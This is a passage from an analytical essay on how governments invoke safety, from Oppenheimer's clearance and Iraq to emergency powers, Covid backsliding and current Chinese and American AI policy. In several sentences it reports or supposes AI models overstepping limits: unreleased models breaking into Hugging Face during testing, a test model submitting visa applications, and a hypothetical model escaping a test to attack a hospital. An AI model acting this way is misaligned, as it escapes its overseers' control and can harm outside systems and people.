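The commission's control over secrets also let it decide who could advise the government. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, and in 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance. A three-member board held a hearing the next spring and found him loyal, but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June 1954, the day before the clearance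 was due to expire.

The commission's concerns had a factual basis. Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets, and Oppenheimer had had communist friends and admitted lying to a security officer about an approach on the Soviets' behalf. But the government had known most of this for years and had cleared him anyway. By the time it reconsidered his clearance, he had lost an argument about weapons policy and made an enemy of the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. The board's majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, although the commissioners said they based their decision on his character and associations. Strauss received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the government withheld documents from the lawyers.

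Revoking Oppenheimer's security clearance brought no obvious gain in safety. He could not forget what he knew, and the Atomic Energy Commission could have stopped consulting him by letting the clearance lapse. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb gained more, because their best-known opponent could no longer argue with them inside the government. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision, saying the commission had broken its own rules.

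### Weapons in Iraq

In October 2002 President George W. Bush warned that final proof of Iraq's nuclear programme could come as a mushroom cloud. American intelligence agencies had just judged that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had used poison gas in the 1980s and had hidden nuclear work from inspectors before 1991.

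United Nations inspectors returned that November. In under four months they made more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, and found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and said that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were fakes. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. An American-led team of more than 1,000 people then searched the country. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed nearly all its chemical weapons in 1991, although Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild some of them once sanctions ended.

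A warning can be false without being a pretext. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons, but it found no sign that political pressure had changed their conclusions. Its mandate did not cover how politicians used those conclusions. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in May 2003 that officials had several reasons for the war and had settled on weapons as the central one because everyone could agree on it. For an official who would have wanted the invasion anyway, the weapons were a pretext even if he believed they existed.

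In October 2002, Congress authorised the president to use force against Iraq. The Trump administration cited that authorisation in January 2020 to justify killing the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Congress did not repeal it until December 2025. Iraq had no significant stockpile of weapons of mass destruction for the war to remove, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

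### Inspecting the material

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The treaty allows nuclear weapons only to the five members that had tested one before 1967, and requires its other members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

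The inspections are mostly accounting. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant's records list 100 kilograms and the inspectors can find only 92, the government has to explain the difference. This method failed in Iraq in the 1980s because the secret work took place away from the declared material. In 1997 the agency drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared sites, though each country chooses whether to sign it.

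The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons. American allies such as West Germany and Japan had less need for them because the United States had promised to defend them. Weapons programmes are also expensive. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament but still have their weapons. But South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors check its records.

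This system gives inspectors power mainly over governments. They can demand an explanation for missing plutonium, but they cannot arrest a physicist or stop a magazine from printing an article. Their evidence also lets other countries check a warning, and in March 2003 it was better than the evidence from American intelligence agencies. It did not stop the invasion of Iraq, because the International Atomic Energy Agency can report to the Security Council but cannot restrain a great power.

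### The Clipper chip

American officials had much less control over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s companies and hobbyists could make encryption strong enough to defeat a wiretap. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip for telephones that would protect calls from everyone except the police. The administration argued that terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals could otherwise use encryption to hide their communications.

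The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, designed the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. The block also contained the chip's serial number and a checksum that let the receiving chip confirm the block was genuine. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

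Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype and showed in 1994 that the 16-bit checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed made-up blocks to a chip until it accepted one, which would take about 40 minutes on average. The call would then work normally, but police who opened the block would find nonsense. A criminal could therefore use the government's strong encryption without the government being able to listen in.

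The plan had failed by 1996, and it probably would have failed even without the flaw. The chip was voluntary, so a careful criminal could buy something else or use PGP, a free encryption program that had been spreading since 1991. Officials could have solved this problem by banning other encryption, but they said they had no plans to do so. Foreign customers had little reason to want telephones that American officials could tap. The agency also kept the encryption method secret, so buyers had to trust that it was strong.

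The danger from encryption was real, though smaller at the time than the warnings implied. Congress later required officials to report how often investigators encountered encryption in wiretaps. In 2000, they encountered it in 22 wiretaps, and it did not prevent them from reading the messages in any. Encryption became a more serious obstacle once strong encryption was standard on mobile phones.

Clipper gave the government almost no lasting power, but a less famous law that Congress passed in October 1994 is still in force. It requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them. Thirty years after it passed, hackers linked to China broke into several American telephone companies and reportedly reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps, so the access built for police had also become a target for spies.

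### Charities and terrorist money

Some charities have funded terrorism. In 2008 a Texas jury convicted five leaders of the Holy Land Foundation, once the largest Muslim charity in the United States, of sending money to Hamas. The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, it told countries to review their laws on non-profit organisations, which it called "particularly vulnerable" to terrorists. This standard is now known as Recommendation 8.

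The task force cannot pass laws, but it evaluates countries and publishes a "grey list" of those with weak controls, which banks and investors take seriously. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. A government that wanted to control charities could therefore tell the public, with some truth, that it had to satisfy an international body.

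Turkey's government seems to have used an international standard on terrorist financing mainly for other purposes. The Financial Action Task Force published a critical evaluation of Turkey in December 2019, and a year later the Turkish parliament passed a law against financing weapons of mass destruction. Most of the law's articles dealt with other things. One let the interior minister suspend people from running an association if prosecutors had charged them with terrorism offences. Prosecutors had already brought such charges against many critics of the government. In summer 2020 a court had convicted a former head of Amnesty International's Turkish branch, though a higher court later overturned the conviction. The task force still put Turkey on its grey list in October 2021, and urged it not to disrupt the legitimate work of charities.

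In 2020, Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the account records of dozens of journalists, activists and organisations, including investigative news outlets that had reported on corruption. It cited its powers against terrorist financing.

Charities spent years lobbying the task force, which changed the rule in stages. In 2016 it dropped the claim that non-profits were particularly vulnerable and asked countries to match their controls to the risk. In 2021 it acknowledged that governments had misused its standards. The revision of November 2023 requires countries to identify which organisations are at risk and to apply only focused, proportionate measures, without unduly disrupting legitimate work. The correction came after 22 years and did not repeal any national law. Governments have published little evidence that broad controls on charities, as distinct from prosecutions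 of particular people such as the Holy Land case, prevented attacks.

### What constitutions allow in an emergency

A few well-known cases cannot show how governments usually behave, so some researchers have counted *states of emergency*. These are legal declarations that give a government *emergency powers*, which it would not normally have and which are usually temporary. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

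One study scored 351 current and former constitutions on six criteria: who can declare an emergency, who has to approve it, which events justify it, and whether the government may then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, or censor the press and seize property. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more power for the executive. Ghana's score rose from 0.14 at independence in 1957 to 0.51 in 1969, and Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31.

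Rulers may behave differently under similar constitutions. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 emergency declarations, identified 115 (13%) as unlawful, and found that autocratic governments were more likely to break their constitutions. But the text of a constitution can still help a court or legislature that is willing to use it. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that require someone other than the declarer to approve an emergency rose from 44% in 1950 to 56% in 2017. Bjørnskov and Voigt also report that the share of constitutions that set a time limit on emergencies and let the legislature decide on any extension rose from just under 19% in 1979 to 36% in 2017.

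The index adds up the six parts with equal weight, because there is no accepted theory of which matters most. A constitution that lets a president dissolve parliament could therefore score the same as one that merely lists more kinds of disaster. The index also leaves out ordinary statutes, which contain most American emergency powers. A national emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025, because each later president had renewed it. The AI bills now in Congress would create their powers by statute, so the index would leave those powers out too.

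### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk were 2% in a normal year, it would be 3.5% in an emergency year, and most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) described an earlier version, in which the figure was 59%. That version measured democracy with data from a project that collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts, and it identified 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. It accounted for differences in economic development and inequality. When an emergency coincided with a serious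 decline, democracy later collapsed 86% of the time.

Neither version could measure what leaders intended, and that could explain the whole result. Imagine 100 democracies. Twenty have leaders who want to be autocrats, and half of these leaders erode democracy whether or not they declare an emergency. The other 80 have ordinary leaders, 5% of whom preside over a decline, again regardless of any emergency. Half of the would-be autocrats declare emergencies, compared with a quarter of the ordinary leaders.

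| | Countries | Countries that decline | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency declared** | 30 (10 would-be autocrats, 20 ordinary leaders) | 6 (5 and 1) | 20% |
| **No emergency** | 70 (10 would-be autocrats, 60 ordinary leaders) | 8 (5 and 3) | 11.4% |

In this example, emergencies have no effect, yet the countries with an emergency are 75% more likely to decline, the same figure Lührmann and Rooney found.

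Real cases look like a mixture of the two explanations. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency. According to Good Authority, his government then jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut 1,500 civil groups. Erdoğan had been pressuring journalists and judges for years before the coup attempt, so the emergency did not start Turkey's democratic decline, but he could hardly have done so much so fast without it. When the emergency ended in 2018, parliament wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. In Hungary, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, the decline had begun in 2010, a decade before Viktor Orbán's government used Covid-19 to obtain the power to rule by decree.

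One way to separate the explanations is to look at emergencies that leaders did not choose, such as earthquakes. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found that emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those declared over domestic, man-made events were. This suggests that an emergency declaration does little harm by itself. However, man-made crises may damage democracy directly or give a ruler opponents to blame, so this comparison cannot isolate the ruler's intentions.

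Other institutions can also stop a leader who claims emergency powers. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea on 3 December 2024, legislators climbed over fences to get into the National Assembly and voted to lift it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

### Democratic standards during Covid-19

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments faced the same danger at almost the same time. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) tracked 144 countries from March to December 2020. It used 15 indicators to score seven kinds of violation of democratic standards and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1. Its standards came mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency if the measures are necessary, proportionate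 and not discriminatory. Lockdowns counted as violations only if they were indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced, and postponed elections did not count at all.

| Violation | Countries |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
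| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breach of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abusive enforcement | 6 |

Only 14 countries had no violations. Autocracies committed more on average, but democracies committed them too. The media figure probably overstates how much governments restricted the press in response to the virus. The researchers could not always separate new restrictions from old ones, so they told their coders to consider press freedom in general. A country that had censored newspapers for decades could appear in the table without having done anything new.

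Edgell and colleagues then tested whether governments that broke the standards had fewer deaths. They compared scores with reported Covid-19 deaths per million people, adjusting for health spending, the population's age and health, the level of democracy and deaths in the previous quarter. They found no overall link (p = 0.524, meaning chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about half the time). Abusive enforcement was associated with more deaths, perhaps because violence made people less willing to cooperate, or because police became violent where people were already ignoring the rules.

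Countries that restricted the media tended to report fewer deaths. The researchers suspect that governments that controlled the press could hide deaths more easily. Excess deaths, the number above the average for previous years, are harder to hide. They had no significant link with the overall index either, but countries that restricted the media still tended to have fewer of them, so concealment may not be the whole explanation. Only 63 of the countries had excess-death figures, and none of those was in sub-Saharan Africa.

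Finding no link does not show that the violations had no effect. Countries with more violations had more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and fewer in the fourth, so the two results cancelled out. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that more democratic countries had lower excess mortality, but that finding is about their political systems, not what they did in the emergency. A government that says it had to jail reporters or suspend parliament to save lives should still have to produce evidence, and these studies provide little. They give no reason to think that lockdowns failed, because Edgell and colleagues deliberately excluded ordinary lockdowns.

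Many governments did give power back. The index fell in 55 countries between the second and fourth quarters of 2020, stayed the same in 66 and rose in 14. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) followed the same countries for longer and found that violations tended to come early and then decline, although they stayed high in the Middle East and North Africa and in Asia and the Pacific. In Hungary, parliament ended Orbán's first decree powers in June 2020, but his government declared another emergency that November and, in May 2022, one over the war in Ukraine.

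During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments officially notified other countries that they were suspending certain treaty rights, a step called derogation. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that derogation helped to limit abuse in countries where democracy was not already declining, but did not always do so in countries where it was, which seem to have needed the procedure more.

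### What old cases can show about AI

People remember the Oppenheimer hearing and the Iraq war because they were scandals, but few remember how New York City dealt with smallpox in 1947. After a traveller brought in the disease, the city vaccinated several million people in about a month. Twelve people caught it and two died. The clinics then closed, and the health department gained no lasting control over the city. A critic of AI regulation can make Iraq sound typical, and a supporter can do the same with smallpox or the ozone treaty that DuPont once resisted. Nobody has a full list of past warnings from which to draw a fair sample.

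Cross-country studies avoid part of this problem because they count little-known emergencies as well as notorious ones. But they count only certain kinds of event, such as states of emergency. Strauss did not need a state of emergency to get rid of Oppenheimer, and Bush did not need one to invade Iraq. An AI official who used a licensing law to punish a critic would not appear in Lührmann and Rooney's data either. Successful safety measures are also hard to identify afterwards. If secrecy did stop some government from building a nuclear bomb in the 1950s, that government had no reason to announce it.

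AI also differs from the bomb in who owns it. In 1946 the American government already owned the laboratories, the material and the weapons, and Congress only had to decide which officials would control them. Private companies own today's frontier models and most of the computers that run them. In this respect AI is closer to encryption, which officials could not control in 1993 because other people already had it. But anyone with a computer could copy the encryption program PGP, while only a few companies can train a frontier model.

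When private companies own AI models, a government has less direct power and depends more on what the companies tell it. Whether a developer says its new model is dangerous or safe, a minister needs someone as independent as the UN inspectors in Iraq to examine the model.

A company can also resist a government in ways that Oppenheimer could not, since it has lawyers, money and customers who may object. These advantages help only if the company wants to resist. After the September 11 attacks, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without warrants, and customers sued them when the programme became public. In 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity from the lawsuits.

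## How governments now use the words AI safety

A government that promises AI safety may want to protect the public from the technology, protect the state from its enemies, or make companies do what the ruler wants. The first two are especially easy to confuse in Chinese, because one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security.

A reader can usually tell different uses of "AI safety" apart in a legal text by asking who the text protects, from what, and who decides whether someone has broken it. Illinois's SB 315 is an easy case because it protects the public from large-scale deaths, injuries and property damage, and a developer accused of breaking it can defend itself in court. A hypothetical clause forbidding AI output that "disturbs social order" would name no victim, and a peaceful strike could count as a disturbance. If a ministry applied that clause and no judge would overrule it,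 the clause would protect whoever controls the ministry.

### China's rules for chatbots

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. It requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) explains that providers must restrict content that could subvert state power, incite secession or disrupt economic and social order. They must also avoid training data that would lead a model to harm China's image. Officials and courts interpret these terms broadly.

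The measures also include ordinary public protections, such as rules on privacy and discrimination, but they exempt models that a developer has not offered to the public. Someone worried about losing control of AI would want to cover those models, since OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. The exemption makes more sense if the concern is what the public reads. Officials may only have wanted to spare researchers paperwork, but the measures still don't address a dangerous model in a laboratory.

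Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who work for a free-speech research centre, also criticise vague wording in European Union rules, which make companies reduce "negative effects on society as a whole". Unlike companies in China, those in Europe can challenge the regulator before an independent court. In the United States, a federal judge struck down a California law on political deepfakes because it restricted free speech.

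In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft included protections for both users and the state. Rules for these services took effect in July 2026.

| Requirement in the draft | Who it protects | From what |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes over the conversation when a user threatens suicide | The user | Self-harm |
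| The service reminds users to take a break after two hours | The user | Dependence |
| Children need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Children | Dependence and manipulation |
| Services must not endanger national security or damage national honour | The state | Rebellion, but also criticism |
| Training data must conform to core socialist values | The Communist Party | Ideas it disapproves of |

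Parents in any country might want the first three. A similar California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind children to take breaks. But a company that wants to offer a companion app in China must also satisfy the political clauses.

### Chinese work on frontier risks

Chinese officials use "safety" to mean more than the censorship in these rules, and both they and Chinese scientists have worked on the dangers of frontier AI.

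In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a standard that covers both political content and dangerous AI capabilities. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. A provider must compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider must also compile 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a company cannot pass by refusing everything political. The committee also told providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for those dangers.

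The committee went further that September, describing in a governance framework a future in which AI could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. It revised the framework a year later. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. In July the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It reported that none had crossed its red lines. Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, had already joined Hinton and Bengio in calling for an international ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval.

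Some of this could be diplomacy. A country with fewer advanced chips benefits from looking responsible, and from anything that slows the leader down. But diplomacy doesn't explain the laboratory's technical work well, and the red lines would bind Chinese companies too. The concern looks real, but most of the work on frontier risks is guidance and research, while the rules on political content are binding.

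Censorship could also make frontier AI more dangerous. If an engineer discovered that a Chinese model had escaped from a test, officials could suppress the news on the grounds that it would disturb social order.

In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released on 26 July 2025, China describes AI as a public good for the international community and promises to govern it safely. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama warn that Beijing could use such plans to export its censorship. In their comparison of six AI powers, China ranked last for protecting free expression and the United States ranked first. The ranking is a good reason to reject Chinese definitions of harmful content, but it did not measure frontier safety. Another government could agree to share reports of AI accidents with China without agreeing on what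 chatbots may say about Taiwan.

### "Woke AI" and "super intelligence"

Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, shares some vocabulary with the Chinese measures. China requires training data to be true, accurate and objective. The American order requires models to be truthful and to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". But the Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public, whereas the American order applies only to models the federal government buys. A company can largely comply by disclosing its specifications and test results, and one that refuses loses the government as a customer but can stay in business.

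Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama therefore consider the operative part of the order largely reasonable, despite an introduction that calls diversity policies "an existential threat to reliable AI". This describes a dispute about bias in the language of catastrophe. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's aim as keeping models with ideological biases or social agendas out of government. That would benefit people who depend on public services if officials applied the order evenly. But an official who rejected a model for progressive bias and accepted one with an equally strong conservative bias would be using the order to enforce the president's opinions.

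On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, cites no danger and contains no protections. The stated reason is that the old name undersells the technology. Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also had a political reason to change the subject, because a Quinnipiac poll had found that 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI.

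Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm analysis, found that the order imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence", which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban is much narrower, but under the official American definition, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would cover spam filters too. There is no evidence that Trump intended this, but it makes the campaigners' proposal harder to discuss.

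On 8 October Trump went beyond the order and posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the term "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that he named no consequences. On 27 October, angry that *The Wall Street Journal* still used the term, he said he would soon ban it in "all relevant documents, and everything else", according to Townhall's *Donald Trump Just Declared War on This Term* (2026). The order binds only agencies, and courts limit how far he can press newspapers and companies (Stanciuc, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, 2026).

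An order with no penalties can still change how companies behave. Meta and Musk adopted the new term. Arnold & Porter advised companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, because the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old ones. A company bidding for a federal contract loses nothing by switching to "SI", and might annoy an official if it keeps writing "AI". Officials can therefore tell from a company's choice of word whether it is willing to go along with the president, but not whether its models are safe. Trump has also renamed the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario, so the order may reflect a habit of renaming things more than a plan for AI. In either case, it serves the president's wishes and not public safety.

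### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has more to do with safety. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. One of them, Scott Kupor, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. That firm's founders fund Leading the Future, the political network that wants light regulation.

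The defenders argue that someone had to coordinate the government's work on AI. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had already described advanced AI as a security matter that requires "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies". If a model escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers, the FBI might investigate the crime, the cybersecurity agency might help the hospital, the Federal Trade Commission might ask whether the developer had misled its customers, and the intelligence agencies might want to know whether foreign spies had copied the model. Each could wait for another to act, and the developer might not know whom to call.

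The Super Intelligence Force plans to create a single system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). This would be useful even to people who distrust Trump. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case was a model Anthropic was testing that had submitted visa applications. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter covers threats to the water supply, biosecurity and civil liberties, as well as the cost of too much regulation.

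But coordination does not require an intelligence chief. Clayton will see secret evidence about foreign threats that another chair might not, but secrecy also makes his decisions hard to check. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that, under the voluntary review Trump set up in June, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from preparing their models for it, but also prevents the public from checking whether officials treat a critic's model and a donor's model alike.

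Clayton puts the danger of losing the AI race ahead of the others. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that leading the race would help America deal with the other risks. A reader who thinks the race itself makes an accident more likely would disagree, even if Clayton is being honest.

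In October the Force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated", but the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, so companies there know when a report is late. The Force's warning sets no deadline, so an official could punish one company for waiting two days and forgive another for waiting ten. The charter proposes studying whether reporting should become a legal duty, and such a duty would partly solve this problem.

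In early December the Force was still relying on voluntary promises. On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Force's report to Trump is due on 12 February, at the end of its 120 days. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The coordination can still be useful without one, but a later president could abolish the group as easily as Trump created it.

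### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had created in a memo on 13 October. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend which AI crimes to prioritise and keep offices from interfering with each other's work. The memo lists the threats as foreign states, international criminals, fraudsters and other lawbreakers. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that one of the task force's leaders also said the department would press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

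The new body absorbed an AI task force that the department had created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The same officials therefore coordinate both the prosecution of people who misuse AI and lawsuits against states that regulate it. They could end up challenging a state law that restrains a dangerous developer.

Under the memo, prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. This could prevent two offices from charging the same hacker in incompatible ways. It could also warn political appointees that prosecutors were about to charge a donor's company. Department leaders can already supervise prosecutors, so the memo mainly gives them earlier knowledge of cases. Prosecutors may skip the notice in an emergency, and the process is not supposed to slow cases down. Evidence of abuse would be a series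 of strong cases against the president's allies that ended soon after notification, while similar cases against his critics went ahead.

### Michael Gregory's argument

Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argued in the Miami Herald in June 2026 (*From oversight to coercion*) that governments can turn AI safety into a means of coercion. He wrote that authoritarian control of technology often works by discrediting protections, without open censorship. The order on "woke AI" left companies free to keep their safeguards, but the label made those safeguards politically harder to keep, and government contracts then added a financial cost. Gregory believes that the meaning of safety has shifted as a result, from protecting the public to making AI controllable by the state, and that this can happen without companies lying.

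He describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up with a result they like less than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies compete for $2 billion of government work, and officials prefer suppliers with fewer restrictions. If both keep their safeguards, or both drop them, each gets $1 billion. If only one drops them, it gets the full $2 billion. Each company therefore earns $1 billion more by dropping its safeguards, whatever its competitor does. But if both drop them, they lose the safeguards and earn no more than if both had kept them.

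A company will hold out only if giving in would hurt it more in other ways, or if it values the safeguards enough for their own sake. Anthropic refused to drop its limits in its dispute with the Pentagon, so contract money does not always decide what a company does. But OpenAI took the work, as the model predicts. There is also evidence of informal pressure outside contracts. Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta had relaxed its content rules because of his threats against Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive.

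Some of Gregory's other evidence is weaker. He cites the loss of safety teams at OpenAI and Microsoft as part of the same pattern, but both losses came before Trump returned to office. Microsoft cut its ethics team in 2023, and OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, in 2024. Competition between companies is a better explanation.

The Chinese rules support Gregory's claim that authoritarian governments use safety regulation to force companies to comply, but they also show that the claim is too broad. A rule that requires chatbot companies to help suicidal users protects those users even though an authoritarian government enforces it.

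He also warns that giving the government more authority over AI companies may not protect citizens. He is right, but this is a poor argument for leaving AI unregulated. In his main example, officials relied on the government's purchasing power and a national security label and needed no AI safety law. A law could have helped the companies resist. If Congress required every supplier to keep a particular safeguard, neither company in the example could win the other's $1 billion by dropping it.

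### Control without alarm

Trump's case shows that a leader can gain power over AI without frightening anyone about extinction. He called the warnings that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, yet he wants to decide what everyone calls the technology, and the Force's findings go to him and his chief of staff. His positions can be consistent, because a person can dismiss extinction and still worry about hackers or China. But they do not fit a simpler account than Gregory's, that politicians exaggerate the danger of AI to gain power.

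Denying that AI is dangerous can even help a president gain power over AI companies. If the public believes AI poses no serious threat, Congress has little reason to create an independent regulator or pass rules that a court could enforce. The president still controls federal contracts, chip exports and prosecutions, so companies depend on his goodwill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the government to challenge state AI laws and to restrict funding for states whose laws it considered too burdensome. If he removes state rules without replacing them, even more will depend on his decisions.

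There is a precedent from Covid-19. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus did not need a health emergency to suppress his opponents. In 2020 he dismissed fear of the virus as a psychosis and imposed no national lockdown, but his police detained thousands of protesters after a disputed election that August.

Many people who reject warnings about AI do not want presidents to have this kind of power over companies. A supporter of small government who thinks extinction is a fantasy may want to reduce presidents' power over companies. One way to distinguish the two positions is to see whether a leader who opposes regulation also gives up his own discretion. Trump will have a chance to do so when he receives the Force's report in February. He could ask Congress for a reporting deadline that applies equally to every company and that courts can enforce, or he could let his officials decide which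 delays to tolerate.

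## Testing whether the stated danger is the real reason

Judges regularly have to decide whether an official who cites safety means it. They can't observe motives directly, so they look at what the official did and wrote, and at how the official treated similar cases. Trade law, European human rights law and American law each have a method for this, and readers can use all three to judge policies that never reach a court.

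### Australia's salmon ban

In 1975 Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon because they might carry diseases that would infect Australian fish. Canada wanted to sell Pacific salmon there and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules let a country be as cautious about disease as it likes. But a country breaks the rules if it guards against one risk much more strictly than a comparable one, has no good reason for the difference, and so discriminates or disguises a barrier to trade.

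In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, asked whether Australia treated similar risks the same way. Australia let in frozen herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, although both could carry diseases similar to those in salmon. The judges presumed that these imports were at least as risky as salmon meant for eating. This makes sense because anglers put bait straight into the water.

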